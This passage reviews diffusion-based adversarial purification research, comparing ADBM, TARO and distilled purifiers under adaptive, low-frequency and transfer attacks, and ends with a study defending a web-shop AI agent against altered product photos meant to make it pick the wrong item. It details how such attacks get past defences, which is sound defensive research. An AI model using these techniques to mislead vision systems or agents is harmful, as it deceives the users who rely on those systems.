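Training might improve diffusion purifiers that are poor at removing perturbations. Liu and colleagues create perturbations that fool a fixed classifier after one-step denoising, reshape their values to resemble Gaussian noise, and train the diffusion model to remove them. They report that this consistently improves robustness across several purifiers, attacks and datasets.

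Li and colleagues' adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM) trains on clean images with added noise and a weighted perturbation. The weight follows the same formula as the "noise bridge" in *DBLP*, but $T$ is the step at which purification begins, such as 100 out of 1,000, instead of the noisiest step in the schedule. With the usual noise schedule, this raises the weight at that step to about 0.95, so the model trains on almost the full perturbation and learns to remove it gradually.

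ADBM's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 4.4 percentage points higher than DiffPure's, with similar accuracy on clean images. This gain is more credible than the much larger ones from oblivious tests because Li and colleagues used their own strong attack for the comparison. But it is much smaller than the 25 points DiffPure lost when they measured its robust accuracy properly.

### Low-frequency perturbations

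Kassis and colleagues also devised an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency perturbations. It limits how different the image looks, using LPIPS, a measure based on a neural network's internal features. It does not limit the change to each pixel, so its results are not comparable with accuracy at a per-pixel limit of 8/255.

Random noise does little to hide a change that many neighbouring pixels share. A denoiser is also unlikely to remove such a change, since natural images contain many smooth variations in brightness and colour.

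Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, report that this attack reduced both DiffPure and one-step denoising to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their purifier repeatedly adjusts the image towards a target that combines a diffusion model's estimates at several noise levels. A version that also includes a learned model of adversarial perturbations kept 90.10% accuracy, averaged over three trials on 64 images.

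The high figure for TARO is open to doubt, partly because the main tests approximate the gradient of its repeated adjustments with a single step. The plain version with two noise levels had 88.27% accuracy under these tests at a budget of 8/255, but 71.09% when Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full process on 128 images. The version with the learned model still had 87.50%, about 12 points above the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench. Lee and Kim found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD with EOT against randomized purifiers, so a result this far above the record needs a test with PGD through the full process.

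The collapse of the other purifiers may also depend on how much the attack can visibly change the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* limited the low-frequency attack to the same LPIPS distance as a simple PGD attack, and used both to make adversarial examples on a substitute purifier. The low-frequency examples fooled DiffPure 53.0% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the PGD examples.

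### Attacks that transfer between purifiers

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) asks what an attacker can do without access to the purifier in use. The attacker computes perturbations through a public DDIM purifier with only three denoising steps, then submits the images to other purifiers without any further adjustment. All the systems use the same ResNet-50 classifier, which the attacker knows. The table gives success rates on 500 ImageNet-style images at a budget of 4/255. The average covers eight purifiers and the bare classifier:

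| Attack | Against DiffPure | Average |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier only | 6.0% | 25.7% |
| BPDA with the identity, and EOT | 15.8% | 52.1% |
| Diff-PGD through the DDIM purifier | 49.0% | 66.0% |
| PGD with EOT through the DDIM purifier | 63.6% | 80.4% |

Attacking the classifier alone barely raised DiffPure's error rate above the 4.8% of images it misclassified without an attack. Computing the perturbations through a similar purifier as well raised the success rate tenfold. This attack also worked against quite different purifiers, succeeding 82.2% of the time against JPEG compression. The choice of substitute purifier mattered, since perturbations computed through a simple averaging filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time.

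The transfer attack's 63.6% success rate leaves DiffPure with 36.4% accuracy, below the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues measured with full access to the defence. The two tests used different images but the same classifier architecture and budget. Athalye and colleagues list a transfer attack outperforming a white-box attack as one sign of gradient masking. This result fits the other evidence that the early white-box test was too weak.

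Keeping the purifier secret therefore offers little protection if a similar one is public. The study did not test whether attacks still transfer when the attacker has to guess the classifier too.

### What this implies for distilled purifiers

None of these studies attacks One Step Control Purification or DBLP, so their robustness to an adaptive attacker has to be inferred. The closest measurements come from Li and colleagues, who varied the number of denoising steps in DiffPure and attacked each version on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

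| Denoising steps | DDPM, clean | DDIM, clean | DDPM, attacked | DDIM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.58% | 91.80% | – | 41.41% |
| 5 | 68.75% | 92.38% | 31.25% | 42.16% |
| 10 | 84.77% | 92.18% | 41.02% | 41.02% |
| 100 | 90.49% | 93.50% | 45.83% | 41.21% |

When the attacker had good gradients, DDIM was as robust with one step as with a hundred, to within the results' standard deviation of about one point. This is encouraging for distillation as a way to save time. It also suggests that a distilled purifier should be about as robust as the deterministic process it imitates, which is much less robust than DiffPure first appeared to be.

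When Nie and colleagues replaced DiffPure's random denoising with the deterministic path, accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. In the table, Li and colleagues' figures for the two processes are 45.83% and 41.21%, less than five points apart. The early result for the deterministic path was therefore about right, and most of the gap Nie and colleagues found came from the difficulty of attacking the random one.

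An attacker can also backpropagate exactly through a one-step student without shortening the diffusion chain or using checkpointing. This saves attackers as much computation as it saves testers.

On ImageNet, the published 74% to 75% accuracy under attack for the distilled purifiers at 4/255 comes from attacks on the classifier alone. An adaptive attack would probably bring it much closer to the 22% to 41% measured for DiffPure with a ResNet-50. This is a guess, because the distilled purifiers use a different diffusion model from DiffPure, work on compressed codes and receive an edge map. Liu and colleagues' experiment also suggests that an attacker who knows the seed could probably remove most of their remaining robustness, because they add random noise only at the start, like DDIM.

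Some evidence suggests that the students might do better than plain one-step denoising. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked purifiers that compress and rebuild an image. With two of these, they could adjust how realistic the rebuilt images looked. At 4/255 on ImageNet, the more realistic setting raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under adaptive attack from 26.68% to 39.00% with one purifier and from 16.30% to 34.50% with the other. These purifiers are deterministic, so secret noise cannot explain the difference, and Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain it either. Consistency models produce sharper images than one-step denoising and might benefit in the same way. However, these attacks generally used only ten steps of PGD, so longer ones might narrow the gap.

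### A purifier for web pages

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) gives more favourable evidence for short diffusion purifiers. It tests an AI agent that looks at a web-shop page with five products and picks the one the user asked for. To make the agent choose a wrong product, the attacker can alter that product's photo by up to 64/255 per pixel value, which is a visible change. The purifier is a diffusion model that cleans the page in four denoising steps or fewer.

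The table shows the agent's accuracy on 60 pages. Unaware attackers know the agent's model but not the defence, while adaptive attackers optimise the perturbation through both:

| Defence | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Four-step purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Four-step purifier, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Two-step purifier | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
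| Added Gaussian noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The adaptive attack lowered the four-step purifier's accuracy by 30 points, but the purifier was still far more accurate under attack than JPEG compression. Both defences reduced accuracy on clean pages by three points. Adding more noise made the purifier considerably more robust but reduced its accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points. Li and colleagues had likewise found on CIFAR-10 that adding more noise made DiffPure more robust but less accurate on clean images.

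Lin and colleagues extended their attack from 60 to 180 steps to test whether it had converged. They also checked that accuracy did not rise with the perturbation budget, since a rise would suggest gradient masking. Both checks are useful, but a weak attack can pass them. Their attack averaged over only two draws of the noise per step, compared with 20 in Li and colleagues' test, and Lin and colleagues describe the adaptive figures as upper bounds on robust accuracy.

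The task may also be easier to defend than image classification. The attacker controls one photo out of five and has to make the agent prefer a particular wrong product. Even with no defence, one set of perturbations, designed to survive compression and resizing, succeeded on only 37 of the 60 pages.

When attackers unaware of the four-step purifier used low-frequency perturbations, the agent usually picked the right product after purification, even though a median of 91% of the perturbation's energy remained in the photo. The purifier therefore did not work by erasing the attack. An adaptive attack, which searches for a perturbation that still misleads the agent after purification, found one on many pages.
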